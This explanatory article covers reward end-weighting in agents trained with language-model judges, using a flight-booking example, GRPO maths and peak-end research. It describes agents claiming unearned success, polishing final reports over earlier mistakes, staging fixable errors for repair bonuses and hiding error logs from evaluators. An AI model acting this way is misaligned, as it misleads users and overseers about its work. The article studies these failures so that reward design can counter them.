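# How reinforcement-learning agents learn to optimize the ending of episodes scored by language-model judges

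## How a language-model judge's score trains an agent

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a score, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers use this method to train agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser, a booking system or a code editor. No program can check the results of many such tasks, so a second language model, the judge, reads all or part of the record of the agent's work and returns a number or a verdict as the score. If this single score for the whole task depends mostly on the last steps, training can reinforce polished final steps and a confident closing message, while earlier mistakes barely lower the score.

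An episode is one attempt at a task, from the request to the agent's last message. Its trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions, tool results and messages. The policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. The ending is the last steps of an episode, including the final report, which is the closing message where the agent says what it did and whether it succeeded.

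### One episode from request to score

Suppose a customer asks an airline's service agent to move a Tuesday flight to Thursday, keep an aisle seat and spend as little as possible. The agent looks up the booking, then opens the fare rules for the wrong ticket class and concludes that any change costs 90 euros, although the customer's ticket allows one free change. It searches for Thursday flights, picks one and assigns seat 14C on its second attempt. It calls the booking-change tool, which charges the 90 euros, and reads the new booking back to confirm it. Finally, the agent reports the departure time, the seat and the fee, and wishes the customer a good trip.

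The misread fare rule is an early mistake, a harmful error made well before the ending. Nothing later in the episode reveals it, because the day and seat are right and the fee looks routine. The training software then sends the judge the customer's request, some portion of the trajectory and an instruction to answer 1 if the agent did what the customer asked and 0 if it did not. Suppose the judge returns 1. That score is the only information the training algorithm receives about how the episode went.

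Single scores of this kind are common for agents that operate graphical interfaces. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical reward of 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every step before that, in episodes of 50 to 200 steps. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those steps contributed to the success or failure.

### Why developers use judges, and what the judges read

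A program could check part of the booking task by looking up the date in the airline's database. Such checks are cheap to run and reproducible, but someone has to write one for each task, and they tend to reject good work that takes an unexpected form. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 trajectories of agents working on websites, then compared the labels with the results of the official rule-based checks. Only 55.9% of the episodes that the experts counted as successes passed the checks. One check accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence failed. Human reviewers avoid such errors, but they are too slow and expensive to score episodes in bulk. A language-model judge can work from any request in plain language, and Hu and colleagues consider judges suited to tasks too ambiguous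 for fixed rules. Judges also make errors, which later experiments have measured.

In the simplest setup, the judge receives only the request and the agent's final report. In the booking example, its only evidence of a Thursday flight, a seat and a fee would be the agent's own account. A judge that also receives the final state, which here is the booking record as the agent left it, can detect a false claim about the date but still has no access to the fare rules.

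Judges of web agents often get less than the full record of an episode. In Agent Eval Refine, one of the designs that Lù and colleagues tested, the judge reads the agent's thoughts and actions in order but sees only the last web page, as a screenshot or a caption. It therefore has little independent evidence about what happened before the end. In NNetNav, another design, a language model summarizes how the page changed from step to step. The judge rates the summary from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as success. Only a judge that reads every step with every tool result could compare the fare-rules page with the customer's ticket class.

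Full trajectories are long, and longer input does not always help. When Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge a screenshot of the last page and a text description of its structure, experts agreed with 62.1% of its "success" verdicts, compared with 64.5% when it saw only the screenshot. The gap is small, and the judge was a small model from 2024. Other designers change who gathers the evidence. Hu and colleagues describe SmartSnap, which trains the agent to collect snapshots as proof of its work so that an inexpensive judge can skip the rest, and ProRe, which sends probes into the live environment to check its state. Unlike ProRe, SmartSnap lets the agent under evaluation choose the evidence.

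### GRPO and the shared advantage

To turn scores into changes in the policy, most leading interface agents use what the survey by Hu and colleagues calls policy gradient methods. A prominent one is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics problems. The policy attempts the same task n times, and chance in its choices makes the episodes differ. The judge scores each episode, which gives the scores R₁ to Rₙ. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

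Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

The result Aᵢ is the advantage of episode i, which measures how much better the episode scored than the policy's other attempts at the same task, in units of the group's spread. The group mean replaces a second model that older methods train to predict the expected score. If all n episodes get the same score, the algorithm treats every advantage as zero.

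In its simplest form, the update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

Here aᵢₜ is the action at step t of episode i, hᵢₜ is everything before it in the trajectory, and π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The gradient ∇ log π points towards parameters that make the action more likely, so a positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. Full GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference model. Because the advantage Aᵢ is indexed by episode and not by step, every step of an episode gets the same training signal, computed from the episode's one score, a practice called shared advantage.

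Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the booking task. In one, it misreads the fare rules, pays the needless fee and gets a 1. In another, it finds the free change and also gets a 1. In the other two, it reads the fare rules correctly but books the wrong day, and the judge gives each a 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The +1 that rewards the successful seat assignment also makes the misreading more likely, and the −1 makes the correct reading in the two failed episodes less likely.

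Averaging over many groups corrects much of this if the score reflects the mistake. If the judge lowered the score for every needless fee, misreadings would occur mostly in episodes with negative advantages and would become rarer. If the fee never affects the score, more episodes do not help, because the scores contain no information about the misreading. The shared advantage does not itself favour endings, so any tilt towards them has to come from the score, which is where the theory of end-weighting starts.

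### Why a score may follow the ending

A reward is end-weighted if it changes more with the quality or appearance of late steps than their importance warrants. A reward can come late without being end-weighted. In GRPO, for example, the single score always comes after the last step, but it can depend on any step the judge has read.

Sometimes the score depends mostly on the ending because the judge is given little else. A judge that receives only the final report cannot penalize an agent for misreading a fare rule earlier in the episode, however capable the judge is. The remedy is to give the judge more of the trajectory.

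A judge may also go by the ending even when it has evidence that the agent failed. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to filter a list by an ID, failed several times, and then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the episode successful. In another case, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart, reported exactly that, and stopped. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. The agent's report was accurate, but the judge misread an ending that looked like a completed purchase. Both cases come from judges built on GPT-4o, and they show that the error happens but not how often.

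In some tasks, success depends only on the outcome. If the customer had asked for a Thursday flight at any price, a score based on the final booking record would be correct, because misreading a fare rule along the way would do no harm the customer cared about. The ideal reward in the survey by Hu and colleagues starts with a term for the outcome, worth 1 when the task is complete, and adds guidance for the steps in between.

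To tell whether a correlation between scores and endings reflects a fault in the judge, one therefore has to know what the judge read and what the task required.

### The peak-end rule in people

Psychologists call a similar pattern in human judgment the peak-end rule. People rate a past experience largely by its most intense and final moments, and give little weight to its length.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues gave 32 male students two cold-water trials, one with each hand, in an order that varied between students. In the short trial, the hand stayed in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand went through the same 60 seconds and then stayed in for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. The students then chose which trial to repeat, believing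 that a third would follow. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, even though it included all the pain of the short trial and more. Among the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial; the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a replication without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 chose the long trial. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they did not use this information when choosing.

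Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) collected pain ratings from 154 patients during colonoscopy and 133 during lithotripsy, a shock-wave treatment for kidney stones, and afterwards asked how much total pain each patient remembered. The remembered pain tracked how much the procedure hurt at its worst moment and in its last three minutes. The procedure's length made little difference, although the colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes.

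Those findings were correlations, but Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which added a period of mild discomfort. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale), and this milder ending lowered their rating of the whole procedure's unpleasantness by about a tenth (4.4 against 4.9). The evidence for an effect on behaviour is weaker. Of these patients, 53% later returned for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the others, and the difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for medical history and findings. Remembered discomfort correlated about as strongly with final pain (0.33) as with initial pain (0.32), and more strongly with peak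 pain (0.44) and average pain (0.56).

The peak-end rule holds up better across the wider literature than that last comparison suggests. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of duration or of the beginning. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews some of the effect's limits. The effect weakens as weeks pass between the experience and the rating. In one study of ordinary days, people's ratings followed the time-weighted average of their feelings, and how the day ended had little effect on them.

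A judge scores someone else's episode, so its task is closer to rating another person's experience than to rating one's own. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman in which people read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. Readers judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less bad than 2-5-8, even though it only added five minutes of discomfort. The peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variance in their judgments. Doctors and nurses who rated their colonoscopy patients' overall discomfort, without access to the patients' own ratings, also relied on the worst and last moments.

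### End states in preference learning

Before language-model judges became common, researchers trained agents on the choices of human judges. In preference learning, people compare two recorded stretches of behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain their choices. Researchers usually assume that people add up the value of every step with equal weight. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, warn that the peak-end rule may break this assumption when people watch videos, because viewers remember the later parts better. To reduce the effect, they showed pairs of videos side by side, in endless loops and without a time limit, but they did not measure whether the effect was present.

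Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, did measure something close to it. One of their examples sets a car speeding towards a brick wall, with the crash still to come, against a car that escapes the wall with a scrape. Adding up rewards favours the first clip, which contains no damage yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second. The alternative that Knox and colleagues propose is regret, which for tasks without chance events is

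regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the best total reward still obtainable from a given state. Lower regret means better decisions. To test the idea, they taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 players. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, players still tended to prefer the clip that improved the vehicle's position more from start to end (rank correlation of at least 0.3). Regret also predicted the choices better than summed reward did, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69.

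This sensitivity to where a stretch of behaviour leads is reasonable, because a car about to crash is in a bad position. It belongs with the tasks whose outcome depends on the ending, and it is not evidence of a memory bias. The test also combined start and end values into one quantity, so it did not isolate the end state's contribution.

### Direct tests in language models

Few studies have tested the peak-end rule directly in language models. The closest research is on the order of evidence. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* examined whether models give more weight to early or late evidence, and whether this depends on judging along the way or only at the end. Many models diverged from the human pattern, and the biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors, which is a reason for caution in applying the human results to judges.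 Patients rate pain from memory, whereas a judge has the text of the trajectory in its input while it scores. If the judge gives less weight to an early mistake, the cause may therefore differ from the one in people, and only experiments on judges can establish how large the effect is.

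## Theory: what a policy learns when late steps count for more

We need experiments to measure how much weight judges give to early mistakes, but we can use a simple mathematical model of the judge's score to derive how a given set of weights affects training.

### The score as a weighted sum

Let qₜ measure how well the agent carried out step t of an episode. The value of the episode to the person who asked for the work is

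U = Σₜ wₜ qₜ

where the true weight wₜ measures how much step t matters. The judge's score is

R = Σₜ jₜ qₜ + c·m

Here jₜ is the weight the judge gives to step t, m measures how much success the final report claims, from 0 to 1, and c is how much a full claim raises the score. The reward is end-weighted if the ratio jₜ/wₜ rises towards the end of the episode. If the last step transfers a large sum of money, wₜ and jₜ can both rise steeply without distortion.

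Making the claim m takes the agent no effort, and a higher m raises the score whether or not the work succeeded. Training therefore favours full claims in every episode unless the judge checks them. Suppose the judge catches a false claim with probability p and then subtracts k instead of adding c. A false claim still raises the score on average if (1 − p)c > pk, or equivalently if p < c/(c + k). With c = 0.2 and k = 0.6, the judge has to catch at least a quarter of the false claims to remove the incentive.

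Adding up step scores lets good steps make up for bad ones, but in many tasks they can't. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37%. If the task needs every step to be right, an additive score overrates flawed episodes, whichever steps it weights most.

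When a reward is the sum of separate terms, one term can also rise during training while another falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a run with additive bonuses for good behaviour in which the reward was still rising at step 1302 while accuracy fell. Its remedy is to give the bonuses only when the answer is correct. This works if the correctness check is reliable. If the judge does the checking, a failed episode that it marks as a success also receives the bonuses.

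### What the learning rule does with the score

Training tries to raise the expected score J = Σ P(τ)R(τ), where the sum runs over all possible trajectories τ and P(τ) is the probability that the policy produces τ. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, the gradient is

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

P(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, so only they remain in the gradient. Subtracting an average score from R doesn't change the direction of the expected update, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how much each group counts and can shift the update's direction somewhat when groups are small.

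Apart from that last adjustment, the average update is the gradient of the judge's expected score. The learning rule follows the reward it receives correctly, even though every step gets the same signal. Averaged over everything else that can happen in an episode, the signal for action a after history h is

A(h, a) = E[R | h, a] − E[R | h]

which is exactly how much the action changes the expected score. *Back to the Definition* (2026) treats this step-level advantage as the target that any method of credit assignment should estimate.

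In a single episode, the shared signal can be far from that target. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the update for one token into that token's own contribution and the other tokens' contributions, which act as noise.

The weighted sum gives the size of this noise. If step qualities vary independently and by the same amount, the share of the score's variation that comes from step t is jₜ²/Σj². With four equally weighted steps, each accounts for 25%. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the first step accounts for 2.4% and the last for 86%. A low weight on an early step therefore shrinks the penalty for a mistake there and makes that penalty harder to detect amid the variation from the ending.

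These two kinds of damage respond differently to more data. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) writes the expected squared error of a gradient estimated from B episodes as

squared bias + V/B

where V is the variance from a single episode. A larger batch shrinks the noise. It does nothing about the gap between jₜ and wₜ, because that gap lies in the reward whose gradient the algorithm is estimating.

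### Where limited effort goes

Suppose the booking task has four equally important phases: reading the fare rules, choosing a flight, making the booking and wrapping up. The agent divides one unit of effort (reasoning, tool calls and checks) among them. The quality of a phase is the square root of the effort spent on it, so each additional bit of effort helps less. But the judge weights the phases unequally, at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in that order.

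At the split that maximizes the score, moving a little effort from one phase to another gains nothing, so j/(2√e) must be the same for every phase. Each phase's share of effort is then proportional to the square of the judge's weight on it, e = j²/Σj².

| Phase | True weight | Judge's weight | Effort, even split | Quality, even split | Effort, best for the score | Quality, best for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
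| Reading the fare rules | 0.25 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.50 | 2.4% | 0.15 |
| Choosing a flight | 0.25 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.50 | 2.4% | 0.15 |
| Making the booking | 0.25 | 0.2 | 25% | 0.50 | 9.5% | 0.31 |
| Wrapping up | 0.25 | 0.6 | 25% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.93 |

Moving from the even split to the split the judge scores highest raises the score from 0.50 to 0.65 and lowers true quality from 0.50 to 0.39. A developer who watches only the score sees a 30% improvement while true quality falls by 23%. If the task needs every phase, so that true quality is the product of the four phases' qualities, true quality falls from 0.063 to 0.007.

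The exact figures depend on how fast the returns to effort diminish. If quality is the fifth root of effort, wrapping up gets 68% of the effort instead of 86%. The example also assumes that a better report takes effort that could have gone into the fare rules. An agent that can write a glowing report with almost no effort has no reason to take effort away from the fare rules, although it has little reason to put effort into them either.

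In a 1991 study of pay schemes, the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that people with several duties shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this result to AI rewards and concludes that it can be better to reward a measurable task less precisely than one could, to protect the tasks that nobody can measure. For a judge that can easily recognize a good wrap-up but not a misread rule, this means giving the wrap-up less weight than the judge's accuracy in scoring it would allow.

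Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, proved a general version for AI agents. In their model, the agent acts on a mixture of weights, λ·j + (1 − λ)·w, where λ measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into aspects of quality that the evaluation misses entirely than it would under the true weights. The booking example sets λ to 1. At λ = 0.5, the agent spends 62% of its effort on wrapping up and true quality is 0.46, so a policy that partly shares the user's goals loses less quality.

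Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, λ·j/w + (1 − λ), and state that an aspect with an index above 1 gets too much effort. This is not always true under a fixed budget, because an aspect's share of effort depends on how its weight compares with the others. With three equally important phases and judge's weights of 0.34, 0.01 and 0.65, the phase weighted 0.34 has an index just above 1 when λ is close to 1, yet it gets about 21% of the effort rather than a third. Wang and Huang also find that evaluation covers a vanishing share of quality as an agent gains tools, but this result assumes that a fixed fraction of all tool pairs brings new ways to fail.

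### How a good ending can reinforce a mistake

The effort example takes for granted that training reaches the policy with the highest score. On the way there, the shared advantage can push individual steps in the wrong direction. Take four attempts at the booking task:

| Episode | Early steps | Ending | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean | plain | 0.6 | −0.33 |
| B | mistake | polished | 0.9 | +1.67 |
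| C | mistake | plain | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| D | clean | plain | 0.6 | −0.33 |

The mean score is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.15. Episodes B and C contain the mistake, and their advantages average +0.33, while those of the clean episodes average −0.33. The update therefore makes the mistake more likely, even though the judge penalizes it. With the same plain ending, the mistake lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.5. But the polished ending of episode B adds 0.4, and the shared advantage reinforces the mistake along with the polish.

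If polish is unrelated to the mistake, this error averages out. Suppose the policy polishes half of its endings at random, and each group has two episodes with the mistake and two without. The pair with the mistake gets the higher average score in 5 of the 16 equally likely combinations of endings and the lower one in the other 11. Over many groups, the mistake lowers the average score by the 0.1 penalty, so it becomes rarer.

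Training on more episodes does not stop the policy from learning to make a mistake if it polishes its endings much more often after mistakes. The mistake lowers the score by 0.1 and polish raises it by 0.4, so making the mistake raises the average score when polishing is more than 25 percentage points more frequent after mistakes than after clean work. If the policy polishes 60% of the endings that follow a mistake and 20% of the others, it averages 0.74 with the mistake and 0.68 without it. The learning rule therefore correctly reinforces the mistake, given how the policy currently ends its episodes. The policy could come to polish more after mistakes because errors lead to retries, checks and explanations, which give it more to present at the end.

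The effect may still be temporary. A clean start with a polished ending would score 1.0, more than any episode with the mistake. As training makes polished endings more common in all episodes, their link to the mistake weakens and the penalty starts to count again. The mistake can survive if the policy rarely samples clean starts by then. It also survives if the judge rewards a kind of ending that clean work gives no opportunity for, such as a visible repair.

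### How much averaging can achieve

Researchers disagree about how well a single late score can teach early steps, even when the score is fair. *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) exactly solves a simple case in which an agent chooses a series of velocities to reach a target and is rewarded mostly for where it ends up. The agent first learns to reach the target and later straightens its path, and adding steps does not slow the main phase of learning. The model assumes that each update averages over enough episodes to cancel all noise, so the result does not show how noise affects learning.

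In their solution, the path improves at a rate proportional to α, the strength of a small penalty on effort at every step. If α is zero, the path stops improving as soon as the agent can hit the target. A judge that gives early steps no weight corresponds to that case, so an agent trained on its scores could keep a wasteful or harmful route to a good ending indefinitely.

Emadi is more pessimistic about long episodes. In Emadi's analysis, information about an early step shrinks by a constant factor with each later step, because good and bad starts lead to increasingly similar situations. Beyond a critical horizon, the number of episodes needed to judge a step grows exponentially with its distance from the end. In one example with 10,000 samples, the horizon is about 47 steps for a factor of 0.85 and 72 for a factor of 0.90. Larger groups of attempts help little if the attempts' outcomes are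 correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, a group of any size is equivalent to at most ten independent attempts.

Theoretical results are mixed on whether learning from recorded episodes is harder with only final outcomes than with step-by-step feedback. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) challenges the view that it is inherently harder. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that compressing many step rewards into one number by itself makes learning harder, even in a problem with two actions and no chance events. Emadi reconciles the 2025 paper's optimistic result with exponential decay by noting that the result requires recorded data that cover the situations a good policy would reach, and that this coverage can worsen exponentially as episodes get longer.

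Early mistakes vary in how much evidence they leave. If an agent picks the wrong ticket class and incurs a needless fee, the fee stays in the payment record, where a judge that checks the record can detect it after any number of steps. A poor search query that the agent later replaces may leave no evidence and do no harm.

### Discounting and the recency heuristic

Some algorithms themselves give late steps more weight by discounting the score for every step between an action and the end. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) writes the feedback at step t as a time factor multiplied by the episode's score. The factor is 1 in plain GRPO and a power of the discount in a discounted variant. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the first of 50 steps gets 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8%, of the signal at the last step. The final ten steps, 20% of the episode, get 43% of the total signal. With a discount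 of 0.99, the first step gets 61% of the signal at the last step.

This tilt toward late steps exists even with a perfect judge, and it multiplies with any such tilt in the judge's scoring. If the judge also gives the last step six times the weight of the first, the first step's quality affects the update about 1/74 as strongly as the last step's. Scaling down a step's signal doesn't reverse it on average, so an early mistake that lowers the score still becomes rarer, but more slowly.

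Discounting changes which episodes count as good, because the same score is worth less when it arrives later. In a shopping task from *AdaStep* (2026), two trajectories reach the same product page and both correctly choose the requested flavour. A method that compares discounted results from that page gives that choice an advantage of +3.33 in the shorter trajectory and −1.51 in the longer one. An agent trained this way could learn to skip useful checks.

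Discounting is easy to confuse with the recency heuristic, the older idea that a learner should credit recent actions more than distant ones. It belongs to temporal-difference learning, in which the agent learns to predict future reward and corrects each prediction using the next one. The correction is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward just received, V is the predicted value and γ is the discount. Earlier states also get a share of each correction, and under the heuristic this share never grows with elapsed time.

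Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that estimates converge to the correct values if they follow the heuristic of giving more credit to recent states. They also built a counterexample with two states and no rewards, in which crediting each state only with the error one step later makes the predictions diverge. Favouring recent states does not weight the result towards the end of the episode, because once the value of a late state is right, it corrects the value of the state before it, and so on back to the first state. GRPO has no such predictions, so a discount in a method of that kind weakens the learning signal for early steps.

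### Can value learning create a peak bias by itself?

*Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) claims that value learning can produce something like the peak-end rule without any flaw in the reward. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the value of two ten-step paths. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peak path 12.81.

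The network nevertheless rated the peak path higher when the parameter λ, which sets how far credit reaches back, was between about 0.15 and 0.50. Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the large reward, which changes the network's shared weights so much that many small corrections cannot match it. The bias disappeared when they replaced plain gradient descent with RMSprop, an optimizer that scales down unusually large updates.

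The experiment provides little evidence about endings because the last reward stayed at 6 throughout, so the preference may come entirely from the peak. Part of the preference may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the network didn't learn the steady path's later rewards. The training loss multiplies the error at step t by λᵗ, so at λ = 0.3 the last of the ten steps counts about a fifty-thousandth as much as the first. GRPO avoids this problem, and methods for language models that do predict values usually use optimizers such as AdamW and Muon. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, these optimizers make updates largely independent of the gradient's size. For agents scored by judges, the reward is a much more likely source of end-weighting.

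### When staged errors would pay

Some rewards favour improvement over a good result. If a judge gives extra credit for a visible recovery, an agent can earn it only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a repaired episode scores b more than a clean one, a failed repair scores k less, and the repair works with probability s. Making the error then raises the expected score if s·b is larger than (1 − s)·k. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, repairs have to succeed more than 83% of the time. Training would therefore favour errors that are easy to fix. Ordinary variation between attempts is enough for the algorithm to find this pattern, even if the agent has no plan to deceive.

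Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that they observed this exploit in their own codebase, in training that rewards a model for correcting its first answer. They also tested SCoRe, a published method for training self-correction. It gives each of two attempts 1 point if correct and adds a bonus of 10 × (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the points for the two attempts. In total, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 points, while two right answers earn 2. Despite this incentive, first-answer accuracy rose in their runs from 53.3% to 55.3% on one model and from 27.0% to 32.9% on another, though most other training methods brought the second model to about 37%. SCoRe also penalizes drift from the original model, which may have limited the exploit.

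Potential-based shaping removes the incentive. It assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how far the work has come, and adds to the reward of each step

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

A step that loses progress gets a penalty, and the repair earns back only what the error cost. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted sum is

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

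Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, and traced well-known failures of reward design to bonuses that do not have this form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps in a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the best policy also stays unchanged if the potential depends on the whole history. This matters for judges because their estimate of progress depends on the trajectory so far.

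SCoRe's bonus fails this test because it counts only the change in reward after the first attempt. If the first attempt also earned a bonus of 10 × r₁, the two bonuses would total 10 × r₂ whatever the first answer was, so spoiling that answer would gain nothing.

A bonus that rewards progress but doesn't penalize losing it can give an agent more for losing and regaining progress than for advancing steadily. If an agent's progress rises from 0 to 0.5, falls to 0.2 after an error, and then climbs to 1, its gains add up to 1.3, whereas an agent that climbs steadily gets 1.0. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) proves that every loop that changes the potential earns a positive reward under such a bonus. In the paper's navigation task, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earns about 2.0 in the long run, about as much as reaching the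 goal. None of the agents in 20 training runs with this bonus learned the task. These were small agents in a grid world, so the result supports the mechanism but does not measure how often language-model agents would learn to exploit such a bonus.

The guarantee holds only if the potential is zero once the episode is over. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(final state) remains, and an agent scored by a judge gets a bonus for how finished its work looks at the end. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's judgments of progress as potentials, so that steps which undo progress get negative credit. Its formula keeps the potential of the final state, so a model that overrates this state would inflate the reward.

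Proper shaping also has no effect if every step in an attempt shares one advantage. All attempts in a group start from the same request, so the shaping terms add the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping can only help methods that credit each step separately.

Shaping rewards can leave the best policy unchanged and still lead to bad behaviour during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave their agents a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, and the agents died in lava more than twice as often early in training. The potential was negative everywhere except in states that end the episode, where it had to be zero. Halfway along the path, a step into lava therefore earned about +0.5 immediately, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. The shaping rewards balance out over whole episodes, but an agent early in training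 responds to the immediate ones.

### Deceptive inflation under partial observation

The weights so far have applied to steps the judge could read. A step it cannot see has a weight of zero, and the judge has to infer what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed this situation for human evaluators. For each trajectory, let G be its true value and G_obs the value the evaluator would expect after seeing only the observations. The overestimation error E⁺ is max(G_obs − G, 0), and the underestimation error E⁻ is max(G − G_obs, 0).

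Lang and colleagues compare a trained policy with the best policy for the true objective and define two failures:

- Deceptive inflation means that the trained policy has a higher average E⁺ and looks better to the evaluator.
- Overjustification means that it has a lower average E⁻ and is worse in truth. The agent spends too much of the user's time or money on showing its good work.

They assume that the states fully determine the observations, and that training finds a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value. They prove that this policy must show at least one of the two failures compared with a policy that is best by true value but not by apparent value. On average, apparent value equals true value plus E⁺ minus E⁻. The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the other policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that its E⁺ is higher,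 which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. When the log shows nothing about a package, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. Suppose a visible failure scores −5, a hidden one −9 because the user finds out later, and an untouched system 0. If the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability p, an empty log scores −9p on average. Hiding the error therefore scores higher than showing it when p is below 5/9, or about 56%. In toy experiments, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them honestly exactly where their theory predicted.

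The same paper illustrates overjustification with an agent that turns on long, detailed logs because the evaluator does not trust a short log, even though the user would prefer one. If a judge requires proof of every step, agents could learn to fill their endings with evidence that nobody needs.

Neither failure requires an intention to deceive. Scott Emmons, a co-author, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition deliberately leaves out the agent's internal reasoning. It covers behaviour that trial and error selects because it makes the work look better than it is, as when a child learns to sweep dirt under the couch.

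The proof carries over to a language-model judge if the judge scores each trajectory by its expected value given the observations, but two assumptions need care. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and they don't consider agents that report their own results to the evaluator. An agent that writes a final report does this, so the report has to count as part of the state. The proof also assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. An ideal evaluator that knew exactly how the policy behaves would make no error on average, which suggests updating judges as agents change.

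### Real recovery and repaired appearances

Good agents recover from their errors, and a reward should encourage this. If the booking agent notices that the customer's ticket allows a free change and gets the 90 euros refunded, it has done better than an agent that never notices. A score that penalized early mistakes just as much after they were repaired would give the agent no reason to repair them. Late steps that undo damage are important, and a judge that weights them heavily for that reason is not end-weighted.

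A recovery is real if it improves the state of the work and not only the judge's view of it. A refund changes the airline's records, whereas a closing message that calls the 90 euros the lowest available fee leaves the customer just as much out of pocket. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the refund raises both G and G_obs, while the message raises only G_obs and so increases the overestimation error. A judge can tell the two apart only if it sees evidence that the agent did not write, such as the payment record.

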